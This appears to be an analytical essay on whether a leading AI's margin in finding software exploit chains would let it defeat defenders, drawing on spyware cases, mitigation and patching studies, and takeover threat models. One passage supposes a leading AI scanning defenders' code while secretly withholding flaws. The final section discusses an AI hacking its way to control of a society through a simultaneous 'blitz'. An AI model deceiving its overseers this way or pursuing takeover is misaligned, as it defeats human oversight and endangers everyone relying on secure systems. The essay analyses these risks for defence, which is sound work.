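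If slow fixes leave a 5% backlog of unpatched flaws, a leader that finds nothing the others miss does as well as one with a 5% margin and no backlog. With a 1% margin, a 10% backlog raises the leader's chance of success from 0.6% to 74%. But a weaker attacker could use the same backlog.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The model treats flaws as independent, but dependence can make the leader's chances much worse or much better. Flaws often come in families. Suppose the 100 flaws at each stage belong to five families, and the leader finds either all of a family or none of it. Each stage then in effect has only five flaws, and a leader with a 1% margin gets a full chain about 0.01% of the time instead of 25%. The stages may also depend on one another. If the same insight gives the leader a flaw at all three stages or at none, the chance of a full chain with the same margin and 20 flaws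 per stage rises from 0.6% to 18%.

The stock of flaws also changes as programmers remove old code and add new code, and each change may give the leader another chance. In an extreme case, a browser that replaced all its code every two weeks would give the leader 26 fresh chances a year. With a 0.6% probability of success each time, the leader would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one full chain that year. Real browsers keep most of their code from one version to the next, so the true effect must be much smaller. Waiting for new code also gives the leader's rivals time to catch up.

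The leader may not be able to exploit every flaw it finds. If it could exploit only one in five of the flaws that it alone had found, a 5% margin would in effect be 1%, and with 20 flaws per stage, its chance of completing a chain would fall from 26% to 0.6%. But it could also exploit flaws that others had found and thought harmless. Google and Dolby both underrated flaws that Project Zero then used against the Pixel 9.

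Tests of real models suggest that a leading model's margin may be larger for exploitation than for hacking in general. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute, which tested a second developer's model within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On a test of building working exploits, however, Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

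An AI's advantage may come more from its tools and guidance than from the model itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a test in which one model recovered none of nine bugs on its own, but all nine with elaborate tools and guidance that had taken months to design. A weaker AI with better tools could therefore beat a stronger one without them. The leader may then be whoever has the best combination of model and tools, and who that is can change faster than the ranking of models.

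### Many searches at once

An AI can run many copies of itself, but a spyware vendor can't copy its best researcher. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, including niche systems that attackers used to ignore because they took too much manual work. This removes the limit that skilled labor placed on the size of human attackers' operations.

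The weaker AIs can run many copies too, and together they may have far more computing power than the leader. That helps them find a flaw if each attempt has some chance of success. With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 independent attempts will find the flaw about 95% of the time. But no number of attempts will be enough if a weaker AI can't understand the flaw at all, so only flaws of this kind give the leader a lasting advantage.

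There is a little evidence on which kind is more common. In the comments on *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk*, a reader quotes a test of Mythos on CVE-2024-0519, a Chrome flaw that attackers had exploited in 2024. Security researchers had tried for a year to reproduce it and failed, but Mythos succeeded in one of ten attempts. Succeeding where many experts had failed looks like a real margin. But the low success rate means luck played a large part, and a somewhat weaker model might succeed after more attempts. One flaw can't settle which explanation is right, and the test started from a flaw known to exist, unlike a normal search.

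### Defences that leave less to find

Mitigations such as Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement lower n, the number of usable flaws. If n reaches zero at one unavoidable stage, the leader has no chance of completing a full chain, however large its margin. A defender may therefore gain more by strengthening one such stage than by searching every stage harder for flaws.

But mitigations seldom reduce n to zero, and both Calif and DarkSword's developers found ways around Apple's. Doing so depends on noticing what a defence fails to cover, and a leading AI might be unusually good at that. Defenders can, however, ask their own AIs to look for the same gaps before releasing a mitigation.

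Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Commenters on *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* discuss seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, which has about 10,500 lines of code and cost $350 to $400 a line. One commenter estimates that rebuilding Linux's roughly 40 million lines to the same standard would cost about $16 billion. This very rough figure is based on human labour, and others in the discussion expect AI to reduce it greatly.

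If defenders could prove the important parts of a phone correct, a better bug finder would have far fewer bugs to find there. But a proof covers only what its specification describes. The attackers in Operation Triangulation used an undocumented hardware feature, which a proof of the iPhone's software would probably have missed.

### When defenders get the best model first

In Project Glasswing, the leading model worked for defenders, which reverses the situation in the argument. Mosk compared 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The US firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

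The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Zero-day exploitation became about 70% less likely. Mosk takes this as a sign that the model helped defenders find flaws before attackers did.

That may be so, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If firms disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share falls by more than half, even if attackers are no worse off. Most of the newly found flaws may have been ones attackers didn't have, which would fit Rescorla's argument. Fixing them may still reduce attacks later, since attackers can no longer find them in updated software, but Mosk's data cover only the first few months, which is too short to show this. The data also count flaws that firms chose to publish, and the Chinese firms followed different disclosure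 rules.

The study weakens the idea that extra disclosures simply arm attackers. It gives less support to the hope that having the best model for a few months will take away attackers' existing supply.

Defenders also can't count on getting the best model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, lack of infrastructure or another country's export rules can cut them off, and that a supplier can withdraw access later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer is likely to depend partly on who gets access.

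The problem is harder if the leading AI is itself the attacker. Defenders might ask it to scan their code, and it could report most of the flaws and withhold a few. The defenders couldn't tell a withheld flaw from one that nobody had found. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski similarly argued that all the best AIs in *AI 2027* are on the same side, so they could fail to build the defences that would stop them, or build poor ones. Davidson thought people could catch this by having human experts work on the same task separately and checking what the AI had left out. Weaker AIs could check a scan in a similar way, but only for flaws they can find.

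### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that finds a flaw can't necessarily repair it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, 2026) tested AI models on attack and repair in five private software environments, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. Even when a repair stopped the first exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 later test intervals, or about 18%. That percentage is approximate because the intervals weren't independent. The mixed scores suggest that the balance between attack and repair varies between programs, which makes a single value of m misleading.

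*The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* argues that large software companies such as Microsoft can handle ten or even a hundred times as many fixes for a limited period. Its author worries more about criminals who use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, which used to take months. One reader adds that much of the world's software depends on small projects, some with a single maintainer who can handle one serious flaw a month but not twenty.

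*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* predicts that AI searches for flaws will favour defence in the long run but make the transition dangerous for people who are slow to install fixes. During the transition, a leading AI may not need flaws that only it knows about to attack people with old software, and neither would anyone else with a reasonably good model.

### Easier targets

Most organisations have weaker defences than an iPhone, so the record of phones and browsers may understate what a leading AI could do elsewhere. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more in contests between states and large organisations, but to help attackers against small organisations that can't afford good defences.

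Maschmeyer reasons that defence depends on detection, which AI does well, while attack depends on deception and original ideas, which it does badly. The claim about attack has not held up well, since AI helped Calif's experts throughout their work on the Mac exploit. His prediction also depends on faster patching, and the backlog of 2026 shows that patching has not become faster everywhere.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, think AI could tip the balance further towards attackers, who already have the advantage. They also describe how defenders might catch up. Developers could search for flaws automatically before each release, and organisations could eventually use AI to patch other companies' software without waiting for the maker. They call all of this speculation. Rescorla, in a draft titled *AI security policy* (2026), judges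 that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

Mosk's study gives slight evidence that people looking for flaws move to easier code. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. These researchers were looking for bounties, but criminals may respond the same way, since they also profit from the flaws that are easiest to find.

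An attacker can use easy targets to reach harder ones. *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* describes a hypothetical AI that breaks into one software engineer's accounts and uses the engineer's friendships and access to code to reach others. Such an attack might bypass a well-protected company's defences without any exploit chain. But it also depends less on the leader's capability margin, because many attackers can break into a badly defended target. The leader's advantage then lies mostly in how well it uses the access.

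### From a hacked phone to control of a society

The human attackers wanted information or money, and a hacked phone was often enough to get it. An AI that wanted to control a society would need much more. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, strong defences in other domains won't help. It rates cyber conflict as moderately favouring attackers, though it calls its ratings speculative.

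The theorem is true almost by definition. The spyware cases are little evidence on the separate question of whether hacking would be sufficient, but they do show that wide use can get an exploit discovered and blocked, as happened to Eden. An AI that tried to control millions of devices for long would presumably lose many of its exploits in the same way. It might instead launch what the essay calls a "blitz", attacking everywhere at once and doing its damage before the fixes arrived.

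The essay also points out that defensive AIs would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could use stolen money and computers. But defenders would have legal advantages, such as public money and the cooperation of the authorities. They can also take steps that an attacker can't easily prevent, such as disconnecting a system or replacing a device.

Some kinds of attack may succeed without a lead in capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model might struggle to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one. Software seems more favourable to defenders, because a company that knows about a flaw can usually fix it. The same paper notes that when a field approaches the limit of what better models can achieve, a lead in performance matters little, and the outcome depends on whether the field favours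 attack or defence.

Hacking matters to Buterin partly because an AI could use it to switch off other defences. His hopes for resisting a hostile AI require that it can't disable every country's or city's defences at once, that local authorities keep control of physical security, and that people still want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo replies that France could make its power grid and networks immune to superintelligent hacking and still lose to an army of robots. If he is right, secure software would not be enough to prevent a takeover, and an AI with that much physical power might not need a lead in hacking.
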